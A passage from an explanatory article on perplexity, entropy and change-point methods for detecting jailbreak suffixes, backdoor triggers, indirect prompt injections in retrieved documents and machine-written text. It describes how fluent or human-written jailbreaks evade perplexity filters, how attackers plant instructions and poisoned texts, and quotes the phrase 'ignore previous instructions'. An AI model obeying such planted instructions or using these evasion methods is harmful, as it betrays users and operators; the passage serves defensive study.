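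Windows of 20 tokens had the lowest AUROC for every model, between 0.70 and 0.80. Alshaalan and Rodrigues explain that longer windows average the suffix with more of the harmless text around it. An operator has to choose a window size without knowing how long an attacker's suffix will be.

Windowed perplexity raised many false alarms even at the better window sizes. With Llama 2 7B and the threshold that gave the best F1 score, between 34% and 45% of the flagged prompts were harmless, depending on the window size. Half of the test prompts were attacks. Attacks are much rarer in normal use, so false alarms could easily outnumber real detections there, although a typical harmless prompt may be easier to recognize than the ones in this test. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's own detector, which looks for lasting changes in entropy, had a higher F1 score than windowed perplexity on five of the six models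 and about the same score on the sixth.

### Jailbreaks in ordinary prose

Perplexity filters can miss jailbreaks written by people, because these need not contain strange strings. Alon and Kamfonas reported this limitation in 2023. They collected 79 prompts that people had written to get around GPT-4's safeguards and found that their perplexities were similar to those of ordinary text. The classifier that had caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks caught none of the 23 human-written ones in the test set.

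A later audit found the same weakness with newer models. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested several defenses on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. It used 100 jailbreak prompts written in ordinary prose, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. The perplexity filter test ran every prompt on every model at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, including the 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded.

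Those 3,000 records contain only 100 different prompts, so they provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate attacks would. The successes were also concentrated in a few models. Granite 4.1 accounted for about 260 of the 346, while OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 had none. The detector raised no alarms for any model, so these differences reflect how well each model refuses harmful requests.

The figure of zero may also be unreliable. Pratap and colleagues used a variant of the 2023 filters that compares token scores within a sliding window of 10 tokens. They report no control test on gibberish suffixes, so we don't know whether their detector would have caught even the attacks it was designed for. They also list 803 records as filtered by the token-ratio rule without a score above the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with zero detections. But the main finding is what we would expect from Alon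 and Kamfonas's result and from how perplexity works.

Perplexity measures how unusual the wording is, and harmful requests can have ordinary wording. A question about how to make a poison can be as fluent as one about how to make bread. Jain and colleagues chose their threshold so that every plain harmful request in AdvBench would pass. Their filter was meant to catch adversarial suffixes, and the model was supposed to refuse the harmful request. This approach doesn't help when fluent wording persuades the model to comply.

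Pratap and colleagues report that their jailbreaks had perplexities within or below the normal range, so a filter with a threshold low enough to catch them would also reject most of the harmless prompts.

NVIDIA's library also includes a rule that flags long prompts with low perplexity, rather than prompts with high perplexity. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above 89.79. Many human-written jailbreaks are long and predictable, but so are many legitimate instructions. On a mixed collection of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, the rule flagged 31% of the jailbreaks and 7.4% of the ordinary prompts. NVIDIA found that some of the flagged ordinary prompts were mislabeled, and that a substantial number resembled system prompts, the standing instructions that operators write for their chatbots. The rule could also flag long messages in Russian,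 because GPT-2 gives Russian text such a low perplexity.

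## Can changes from token to token show where text was inserted or altered?

A single perplexity score can't show which part of a prompt raised it, and windowed perplexity works well only if the window length suits the insertion. Another approach, called change-point detection, is to keep every token's score and look for the point where the sequence changes. One standard method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), dates from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on industrial inspection.

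### Adding up small rises

Alshaalan and Rodrigues apply Page's method to entropy. Their detector compares the user's message with the system prompt, which stays the same from one conversation to the next:

1. Record the model's entropy $H_i$ at each token of the system prompt. The median of these values is the baseline $\mu$. The spread is $\sigma = 1.4826 \times \text{median}\,|H_i - \mu|$, where the constant makes $\sigma$ match the standard deviation if the values follow a bell curve. A few extreme tokens have little effect on either number.
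2. Standardize the entropy at each token of the user's message: $Z_t = (H_t - \mu)/\sigma$.
3. Keep a running sum that starts at zero and can't fall below it: $W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k)$. The "slack" $k$ makes the sum grow more slowly. It is zero in the main tests.
4. Raise an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.
5. Go back to the last token where the sum was zero. The estimated start of the insertion is the token after it.

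Suppose the system prompt has a median entropy of 2 nats and a spread of 0.5, and the threshold is 6. The user's message has eight tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy $H$ (nats) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Standardized $Z$ | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Running sum $W$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The sum passes 6 at token 7, which triggers the alarm. It was last zero at token 3, so the estimated start is token 4. A brief rise would not have triggered the alarm. If tokens 6 and 7 had scored −1 and −2, the sum would have fallen from 3 to 2 and then to 0.

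Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that entropy rises inside a fluent suffix because an attacker who wants readable text needs positions where many different tokens would be plausible, which leave room to optimize. Entropy is high at such positions even if the token the attacker picks is not very surprising.

### Results on fluent suffixes

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested their detector on the 1,012 attacks and 1,012 perplexity-matched harmless prompts described in the previous section. Whole-prompt perplexity had AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.51 on these prompts. The table compares the detector with the best windowed perplexity filter for each model. F1 ranges from 0 to 1.

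| Scoring model | Windowed filter, F1 | Change-point detector, F1 | Change-point detector, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

These F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because half of the prompts were attacks and a filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 0.67. The detector's lead is also modest. Alshaalan and Rodrigues split the data into five parts and tested on each in turn. For the Vicuna and Qwen models, the lead was smaller than the standard deviation of the detector's F1 across the parts.

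The detector had no advantage on unfamiliar kinds of attack. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one of the five attack families and tested on that family, the average F1 was 0.47, compared with 0.48 for the best windowed filter. Both scores are low partly because each test had far more harmless prompts than attacks. The two methods' AUROCs were also similar.

The change-point detector did better in a separate test with fewer attacks, for which Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks. With thresholds set for the best F1, a filter with 15-token windows flagged 99% of the harmless prompts. The change-point detector flagged 18% of them and caught 84% of the attacks. This is a large improvement, but few services could block 18% of their harmless traffic.

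### Does the gain come from accumulation?

To find out what made the difference, Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran the same test on Llama 2 7B with surprisal instead of entropy, and with the highest single-token value instead of a running sum.

| Method | Surprisal, F1 | Entropy, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0.874 | 0.818 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 | 0.699 |

Accumulation raised F1 by 0.14 for surprisal and 0.12 for entropy. The choice of signal mattered less, and surprisal did better than entropy. The detector uses entropy, so its advantage over windowed perplexity doesn't come from its choice of signal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt provides a baseline for it. That is a weak reason, since the same pass over the system prompt also gives the surprisal of its tokens.

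The theory behind CUSUM may explain why surprisal did better. If the tokens are independent and both distributions are known, the best quantity to add up at each token is the log-likelihood ratio

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{before}}(x_t)} = -\log p_{\text{before}}(x_t) + \log p_{\text{after}}(x_t)$$

where "before" and "after" refer to the change. The first term on the right is surprisal under a model of ordinary text. Entropy doesn't depend on which token the attacker chose, so it leaves out that information.

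Prompt length might account for part of the gain. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the two groups of prompts by perplexity but not by length, and a running sum has more chances to reach a high value in a longer prompt.

Accumulation also helped much less on a different problem. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measured the delay, in tokens, between the point where a model starts making things up and a detector's alarm. Better scores for each token accounted for most of the reduction in this delay, and accumulation for only about a quarter. A running sum is most useful when each token carries weak evidence and the change lasts for many tokens.

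### Where the alarms fell

With Llama 2 7B, 79.6% of the prompts that set off an alarm were attacks in which the alarm fell inside the suffix. The other 20.4% were harmless prompts, and no alarm came before a suffix began. For windowed filters, 17% to 46% of alarms fell only inside the suffix, depending on the window length. Many of the others came from windows that covered both the end of the request and the start of the suffix.

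The test was easy in one respect, because every suffix ran to the end of its prompt. A late alarm therefore still counted as correct, and a running sum tends to raise the alarm late. The percentages also describe only where the alarm occurred, not how close the estimated start was to the suffix's first token.

Change-point methods can also separate the human-written and machine-written parts of a document. *Segmenting Human-LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (2026) scores each sentence for signs of machine writing and looks for changes in the scores, giving more weight to the more informative sentences.

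Alshaalan and Rodrigues list several limits of their detector:

- **No guarantee of speed.** CUSUM's proofs of optimality assume independent observations and a true likelihood ratio. Neighboring tokens depend on each other, and entropy is only a rough substitute for the ratio.
- **Access.** The detector needs the model's next-token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.
- **Calibration.** The threshold has to suit the harmless traffic of a particular service, and a change in that traffic could make it wrong.
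- **Position.** They tested only suffixes added to a user's request. They left attacks at the start of a prompt, or inside retrieved documents, for future work.

They add that an attacker who knows about the detector could search for suffixes that barely change the entropy.

### Removing a backdoor's trigger word

An older method, designed to counter backdoors, finds inserted words by deleting each word one at a time. Attackers create backdoors by tampering with a model's training. A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as the meaningless word "cf", in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants.

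Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, scored each word by how much its removal lowers the perplexity of the sentence under GPT-2:

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

Here $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and $p_i$ is its perplexity without word $i$. If the paper's example, "I really love cf this 3D movie", had a perplexity of 300 and deleting "cf" lowered it to 80, "cf" would score 220. If deleting "really" instead raised it to 310, "really" would score −10. The defense removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the model.

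Qi and colleagues tested the defense on small text classifiers with five kinds of backdoor. It cut the attacks' success rate by 56 percentage points on average, while accuracy on normal sentences fell by about 1 point. In a closer look at one attack on film reviews, it removed 76% of the trigger words, but 44% of all the words it removed from the altered sentences were not triggers. Most of these were rare words, which language models give low probability even in normal text. Removing them did little harm because a classifier can usually judge a review with a word missing, but a missing word could matter much more in a contract or a line of code.

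The method is weaker when the trigger is a complete sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie". Deleting one word from a fluent sentence may not make the text any more predictable, so no single word stands out. Against these triggers, the success rate fell by an average of about 38 points.

Later attacks avoided out-of-place words. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) reports that ONION missed most sentences that were altered without changing their grammatical structure. Researchers still use ONION to test whether a trigger is well hidden. For example, *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) describes its use on computer code.

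### Swapped words in a model's own answer

Text can also be altered while a model is writing it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) asked 19 open-weight models simple factual questions and replaced every "the" in their answers with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", as soon as the model produced it. The model then had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli tested each model on 10,100 combinations of question and replacement word.

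Cetoli averaged surprisal over the eight tokens after each swap, excluding the swapped word, and subtracted the average for the model's unaltered answer to the same question. Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats per token. Entropy, estimated from the 20 most likely tokens at each step, rose by 0.16 to 0.92 nats. The models always generated the most likely next token, so the rise in surprisal means that they assigned less probability to their top-ranked tokens after a swap than in the unaltered answers.

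Three other language models then judged the replies by majority vote. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies mentioned that a word was odd, but fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been replaced. Replies that mentioned the problem usually gave a wrong explanation. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B apologized for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!"

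The probabilities shifted even in models whose replies rarely mentioned the change. Phi-4's surprisal rose by 0.30 nats, but only 1% of its replies mentioned the odd word. Across models, a larger rise in surprisal didn't go with more frequent mentions. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise, and 13% of its replies mentioned the word, compared with 46% for Qwen2.5-14B, whose surprisal rose by only 0.18 nats.

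But the swaps usually had a visible effect. Between 62% and 97% of replies, depending on the model, became incoherent or repetitive, went off topic or fixated on the swapped-in word. Surprisal may have risen partly because garbled text is hard to continue, regardless of what garbled it. Cetoli also compared each short stretch after a swap with the average of a whole clean answer, which could skew the results because some parts of an answer are harder to predict than others. The benchmark reports average changes, with no threshold or false positive rate, so it doesn't show that an operator could use surprisal to pick out altered answers.

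### Instructions planted in retrieved documents

Many chatbots search the web, a mailbox or a company's files and add what they find to the prompt. An attacker can plant instructions in one of these documents, which is called indirect prompt injection. For example, a comment on a web page might tell the model to send readers to a malicious site. A change-point detector seems well suited to finding such a passage. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes running a cumulative sum over per-token perplexity for this purpose, but the proposal had not yet been implemented. One difficulty is that the text of ordinary web pages also changes abruptly, for example at menus, quotations and tables.

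Simple perplexity filters struggle with readable prompt injections, as they do with readable jailbreaks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, in a test on retrieved emails, perplexity worked extremely well against an automated attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against attacks in readable language. The paper also lists code, web addresses and mathematics as likely sources of false alarms.

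Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, split each retrieved text in two and compare the average surprisal of the halves. They flag a text if the difference is unusual compared with 1,000 texts sampled from the same database. Two equally strange halves would differ little, so they also flag a text if either half has very high surprisal. A further check flags texts that are suspiciously similar to the user's question, because attackers often copy its wording so that the system will retrieve their text.

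On one set of questions, the full method caught 92% of prompt injections and flagged 6% of clean texts. Windowed perplexity caught 81% and flagged 8%, and whole-text perplexity caught 65% and flagged 16%. The similarity check was an important part of this. Cheng and colleagues tested the checks separately against another attack, which plants texts that lead the model to a chosen wrong answer:

| Questions | Surprisal checks alone | Similarity check alone | Full method |
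|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 89% | 70% | 96% |
| MS-MARCO | 65% | 20% | 92% |
| HotpotQA | 71% | 50% | 94% |

A related defense hides only a few influential tokens, one at a time, and measures the probability that a language model gives to each original token. In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025), this probability averaged over 40% in clean documents and under 15% in poisoned ones.

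Probabilities can also help to find the exact extent of an injection once another detector has flagged the document. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, divide the document into short segments and use a fine-tuned language model to find those that contain instructions. An injection often includes other material too, such as a fake review for the model to summarize, and the fine-tuned model tends to miss it. Jia and colleagues therefore use GPT-2 to test whether a suspect passage $S$ fits its surroundings. If $C$ is the user's instruction and the clean text before the passage, and $R$ is the text after it, the score is

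$$\log P(R \mid C) - \log P(R \mid C, S)$$

Suppose the later text has a log-probability of −60 without the suspect passage and −75 with it. The score is the difference, 15. The passage made the later text harder to predict, so it probably doesn't belong. If the passage had instead raised the log-probability to −52, the score would have been −8.

Jia and colleagues measured the overlap between the words they located and the true injection, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding this step raised the overlap from 0.89 to 0.97 for injections at the end of a text, and from 0.83 to 0.92 for injections at random positions. The overlap was still 0.86 when they attacked the step by mixing clean text into the injected material. They also tested the full method on AI agents that use tools in four settings, such as banking and travel. Removing the text it located reduced the attacks' success rate from between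 23% and 92%, depending on the setting, to at most 6%. Much of the method's success comes from the fine-tuned detector, since the overlap was already 0.89 without GPT-2's probabilities.

Other defenses don't use output probabilities. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) uses the model's attention, the internal mechanism that determines how strongly tokens influence one another. It classifies each token as injected or clean and deletes the injected ones.

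Scoring every token also becomes impractical at a large enough scale. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched more than 1.2 billion web pages for planted instructions. It judged that perplexity would take too much computation, so it looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions".

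## How do likelihood-based detectors recognize machine-written text?

Unlike a perplexity filter, which looks for prompts that are too surprising, a detector of machine-written text usually looks for passages that are too predictable. The earliest detectors set a threshold on a passage's average surprisal or something close to it. Later ones estimate how surprising the passage should have been and measure how far its actual surprisal falls below that estimate. Most are zero-shot detectors, which use an existing model's probabilities and need no labeled examples.

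### Why generated text is predictable

Before a model picks its next token, the software that runs it usually adjusts the predicted probabilities. One common adjustment is the **temperature** $T$, which changes the probability of token $v$ from $p(v)$ to

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favor more likely tokens, and as $T$ approaches 0, sampling always picks the most likely token. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) notes that lowering the temperature improves text quality but reduces diversity. Top-k and nucleus sampling, described earlier, instead remove unlikely tokens.

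The earlier prediction gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and has an entropy of 1.75 bits. The table shows how surprising the chosen token is on average under these original probabilities.

| Decoding rule | Probabilities after adjustment | Average surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature near 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Top-k with $k = 2$ | 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0 | 1.33 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.73, 0.18, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.36 |
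| Temperature 1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.37, 0.26, 0.18, 0.18 | 2.00 |

Text looks predictable to the model that wrote it, but a detector usually has to score the text with a different model, because nobody knows which model wrote it or because that model's owner doesn't share its probabilities. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, suggest that detection still works because today's models have nearly identical designs and were probably trained largely on the same web pages. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, add that a model imitates how people write collectively, while an individual writer chooses words to express a particular meaning and has no reason to prefer the statistically likely ones.

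But generated text isn't always predictable. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, took 2,000 human texts and had Llama-3.2-3B write counterparts under 37 decoding settings. The human texts had an average perplexity of 14.3. The machine texts averaged 2.6 at a temperature of 0.5, 11.1 at 0.9, 38.1 at 1.0 and 612 at 1.1. A few garbled texts can raise these averages a lot, so the typical text at a temperature of 1.0 may have a perplexity below 38.1. Still, the usual assumption that machine text has lower perplexity than human text holds only under some decoding settings.

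Detection also depends on the type of model that wrote the text. A diffusion language model fills in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compared one, LLaDA, with an ordinary LLaMA model, both at a temperature of zero. When the models rephrased human text with an average perplexity of 43.0, LLaMA's versions averaged 18.4 and LLaDA's 44.6, so a detector that flags low perplexity would miss LLaDA's. But when the models wrote abstracts from scratch, LLaDA's text had a lower perplexity than LLaMA's (17.3 compared with 25.3).

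### Probability and rank

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) is a tool that helps people spot generated text. It computes each word's probability, the entropy of the prediction, and the word's **rank** among the model's candidates, ordered from most to least likely. It colors each word by rank: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. Generated text is mostly green and yellow, while human writing has more red and purple.

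Using a word's rank instead of its probability partly corrects for open-ended passages. If a model's top choice has a probability of only 2%, that word has a surprisal of 5.6 bits but a rank of 1. In a test on a few hundred articles, with GPT-2 as the scoring model, a classifier based on rank had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one based on average probability. Thirty-five students judged texts correctly 54% of the time unaided and 72% of the time when the words were colored by rank. The machine-written texts came from GPT-2 and a newspaper's automated reporting system.

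Later detectors scored text by averaging the logarithm of each token's rank. *DetectLLM* (2023) uses the ratio of log-likelihood to log-rank.

Entropy alone is a poor signal, and whether machine text has higher or lower entropy than human text can vary. *DetectLLM* found that machine text had lower entropy at low temperatures, but that this pattern weakened as the temperature rose. Gehrmann and colleagues noticed that people choose low-ranked words even where the model's prediction has low entropy, which is a more useful signal. This suggests comparing each word's surprisal with the entropy of the prediction, as Fast-DetectGPT later did.

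### DetectGPT: compare the text with its neighbors

A passage about tax law may be predictable whoever wrote it, so Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) designed *DetectGPT* to compare a passage with slightly rewritten versions of itself, which share its subject and style. They expected rewrites of a model's own text to be less probable than the original, because a model tends to generate wording to which it assigns high probability. Rewriting human text could raise or lower its probability.

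The method has four steps:

1. Blank out random two-word stretches until about 15% of the words are gone.
2. Have another model, T5, fill the gaps. Repeat this to get about 100 rewrites.
3. Compute the log-probability of the original and of every rewrite with the scoring model.
4. Subtract the rewrites' average from the original's log-probability, and divide by the rewrites' standard deviation.

If $\tilde{x}$ is a rewrite of the text $x$, the difference before the division is

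$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\,[\log p(\tilde{x})]$$

Suppose a machine-written passage has a log-probability of −300, and its rewrites average −330 with a standard deviation of 10. Its score is 3. A human-written passage with a log-probability of −400, whose rewrites average −402 with the same standard deviation, scores 0.2.

Mitchell and colleagues interpret $d$ as a measure of curvature. Imagine that each passage is a point on a landscape whose height is its log-probability, $f$, and that a rewrite is a small random step $z$. If steps in opposite directions are equally likely and each coordinate of $z$ has a variance of 1, then

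$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,[f(x+z)] \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H_f(x))$$

where $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The right-hand side is positive at a peak and close to zero on an even slope, however high the slope is. The rewrites have to be sensible for this to work, since random words would lower the probability of any passage. Larger versions of T5 gave better detection, and filling the gaps with random words worked poorly.

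On news articles generated by five models, DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for average log-probability and 0.87 for log-rank. These figures apply when the model that generated the text also scores it. Performance dropped when a different model did the scoring. The method is also slow because the scoring model has to process every rewrite.

### Fast-DetectGPT: compare each token with its alternatives

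Bao and colleagues dropped the rewrites because a model's prediction at each position already gives the probability of every alternative to the token that appeared. *Glimpse* (2024), which adapts the method to commercial models whose predictions are only partly available, gives an example in which a model assigns 37% to "Joe", 24% to "Biden" and 11% to "Donald" after "President". The detector checks whether the actual next word is more or less probable than a typical draw from that list.

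The average surprisal of such draws is the entropy, so when one model does all the work, the score is

$$d(x) = \frac{\sum_i (H_i - s_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

where $s_i$ is the surprisal of token $i$, $H_i$ is the entropy of the model's prediction and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the surprisal that the prediction implies. The numerator is the expected surprisal minus the actual surprisal.

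Suppose all 100 tokens of a text came from the four-token prediction above. The entropy is 1.75 bits per token and the variance is 0.6875, so the denominator is $\sqrt{68.75}$, or about 8.3. If the text's average surprisal is 1.5 bits, the numerator is 25 and the score is about 3. If the average is 1.75 bits, equal to the entropy, the score is 0.

In Bao and colleagues' tests, machine text typically scored around 3. Human text typically scored around 0, as we would expect if the model is well calibrated on human writing.

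The correction also improved detection substantially. When the source model did the scoring, average log-probability alone had an AUROC of 0.868, and entropy alone had 0.505, which is about chance. The score that combines them had 0.989, compared with 0.955 for DetectGPT on the same texts. On news articles, DetectGPT took about 22 hours to do what Fast-DetectGPT did in four minutes.

Bao and colleagues used two smaller models to detect text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available. One model supplied the alternatives and the other scored them, which replaces the entropy in the numerator with the cross-entropy between the two models. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.934, compared with 0.723 for DetectGPT. For ChatGPT alone, however, plain log-probability reached 0.936, close to Fast-DetectGPT's 0.962.

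Correcting for expected surprisal can also make a detector fairer to formal writers. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that scores based on absolute predictability rank formal human writing as more machine-like than informal human writing, while curvature scores such as Fast-DetectGPT's, which make this correction, do not.

### The capybara problem

The source model generates its answer from a prompt, but the detector usually has only the answer. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and it wrote about "Dr. Capy Cosmos", who peers through telescopes. A capybara with a telescope is predictable given the prompt but very unexpected without it. The scoring model, Falcon, gave the passage a perplexity well above the average for human writing, so a detector that flags low perplexity would have classified it as human.

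A prompt can also make the answer look more predictable. If the prompt is "1, 2, 3," then "4, 5, 6" has very low perplexity whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026), in *SPADE*, measure how much a prompt $c$ explains a text $x$ with the **pointwise mutual information**:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x, c) = \log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x)$$

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a prompt and a text is the amount by which the prompt reduces the text's surprisal. Suppose a 100-token story about the capybara has a surprisal of 160 nats given the prompt and 240 nats without it. The PMI is then 80 nats, and hiding the prompt raises the perplexity from about 5 to about 11.

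Jiang and colleagues found that even a generic stand-in for the missing prompt helps. When they put "Make this text more formal and professional:" in front of each text, the resulting PMI separated human from machine writing better than plain likelihood did. Their full method is a trained detector rather than a zero-shot one, because it learns two artificial prompts from labeled examples, one for human writing and one for machine writing, and checks which better explains a new text.

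DetectGPT labeled the machine-written passage about a capybara as human, scoring it 0.14, just under the threshold of 0.17. It did so even though it compares a passage with rewrites on the same subject, which might be expected to help.

### Binoculars: divide by the surprise that two models expect

Hans and colleagues' own detector, Binoculars, uses two closely related models, $p_1$ and $p_2$. It divides the text's average surprisal under $p_2$ by the cross-entropy between the two models:

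$$B(x) = \frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \log p_2(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \sum_v p_1(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p_2(v \mid x_{<i})}$$

The numerator is the log of the perplexity, and the denominator is the two-model cross-entropy described earlier, which is the average surprisal under $p_2$ of tokens sampled from $p_1$. Odd words in a text about a capybara astrophysicist raise the numerator, but they also make both models' predictions of the next token less certain, which raises the denominator. A low ratio means the text is more predictable than its context would suggest.

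Here are two invented texts with the same perplexity:

| | Machine-written capybara story | Letter from a human |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal (nats per token) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Perplexity | 11 | 11 |
| Cross-entropy (nats per token) | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Binoculars score | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A perplexity threshold can't separate the capybara story from the letter. But the story's surprisal was much lower than the models' predictions implied, whereas the letter's was exactly what they implied. Binoculars, the detector from Hans and colleagues, flags scores below 0.901, so it would flag the story and pass the letter. The real capybara passage scored 0.73.

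Fast-DetectGPT subtracts the surprisal from the cross-entropy instead of taking their ratio, then divides the difference by the spread. The difference would be 0.8 nats per token for the capybara story and 0 for the letter. The two methods can disagree about very predictable text. A recipe with a surprisal of 0.6 nats per token and a cross-entropy of 0.8 has the same ratio as the story, but a difference of only 0.2 nats.

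The two models must share a tokenizer, because the denominator compares their probabilities token by token. Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B as $p_1$ and its chat version as $p_2$, and found that the method works best when the two models are about equally good. They reported that the method detected over 90% of the ChatGPT texts in their test sets at a false positive rate of 0.01%, without any training on ChatGPT's writing. Asking a model to write like a pirate reduced the detection rate by only about 1 percentage point.

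The score measures how likely a similar model is to produce the text, which is not quite the same as identifying who wrote it. The US Constitution, which models have largely memorized, scored 0.76, below the human average of about 1. Random strings of tokens averaged about 1.35, well above the human average, even though no person would write them.

Dividing by cross-entropy doesn't fully solve the problem of the unseen prompt. Wang and colleagues had OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct continue the openings of human texts, with and without an instruction. The instruction left the surprisal of OLMo's text about the same but lowered the cross-entropy between the scoring models. On some datasets it fell mainly because the models were more certain, and on others because they agreed more closely. If the cross-entropy of the capybara story fell from 3.2 to 2.6 nats, its score would rise from 0.75 to 0.92, just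 over the threshold. Wang and colleagues' detector therefore looks for peaks in entropy instead.

### How decoding can reverse the score

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both compare a text's surprisal with the value expected if $p_1$ had generated it. For text sampled from $p_1$ at a temperature of 1, the two match on average, so the Fast-DetectGPT score is about 0 and the Binoculars score about 1. Human text typically gets these scores too, so the detectors can recognize machine text only if it is more predictable than text sampled this way. Low temperatures and truncation make text more predictable, and post-training can too, since it often makes a model more confident in its answers.

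Dubois and colleagues tested what happens otherwise. The table gives their AUROCs for text from Llama-3.2-3B, scored with that model and with its chat version.

| Decoding setting | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.947 | 0.993 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.873 | 0.945 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.369 | 0.020 |
| Nucleus sampling, 90% of the probability | 0.890 | 0.973 |
| Top-k, $k = 10$ | 0.920 | 0.992 |
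| Top-k, $k = 1{,}000$ | 0.756 | 0.636 |
| Repetition penalty of 1.05 | 0.444 | 0.071 |

Binoculars ranked almost every machine text generated at a temperature of 1.1 as more human than the human texts. This happens because a higher temperature can raise the average surprisal above its expected value, as in the four-token example, where a temperature of 2 gives 2 bits instead of the expected 1.75 and the ratio is above 1. Dubois and colleagues note that a second threshold for scores that are too high would catch many of these texts. Researchers tried the same remedy for strange images with low surprisal.

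Text generated at the highest temperatures is often nonsense, so a reader would notice it without a detector. The **repetition penalty** matters more in practice. It lowers the probability of tokens already in the text. But ordinary writing constantly reuses words such as "the", so even a small penalty pushes the model toward tokens it would not otherwise choose. The penalty of 1.05 raised the average perplexity to 108. It also left Fast-DetectGPT's scores for human and machine text completely mixed together, so adding a second threshold can't separate them.

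Dubois and colleagues replaced the main scoring model's predictions with an average over all 37 decoding settings. This improved detection slightly for most settings, but detection remained poor for high temperatures and repetition penalties.

The source model was a small base model without post-training. A moderate rise in temperature has less effect on the output of a chatbot that puts nearly all its probability on one token at most steps, so these reversals may be rarer for chatbots at their default settings.

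### Comparing two temperatures

If machine text is detectable because of how it is decoded, a detector could look for signs of the decoding rule itself. Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall (2025) argue that log-likelihood, log-rank and entropy will become less useful as models imitate human writing more closely, so *TempTest* instead looks for a side effect of temperature sampling.

The side effect comes from the denominator in the temperature formula, which makes the adjusted probabilities add up to 1. This denominator varies by position, so two texts that are equally probable at a temperature of 1 can have very different probabilities at a lower temperature.

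For example, consider two texts of two tokens each:

- In text A, the model sees four equally likely options at both positions. The text's probability is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.
- In text B, the model gives one token a probability of 15/16 and another 1/16, and the text contains the unlikely one. The second token is certain. The text's probability is also 1/16.

Perplexity is the same for both. At a temperature of 0.5, text A still has a probability of 1/16, because the four options remain equal. The probability of text B falls to

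$$\frac{(1/16)^2}{(15/16)^2 + (1/16)^2} = \frac{1}{226}$$

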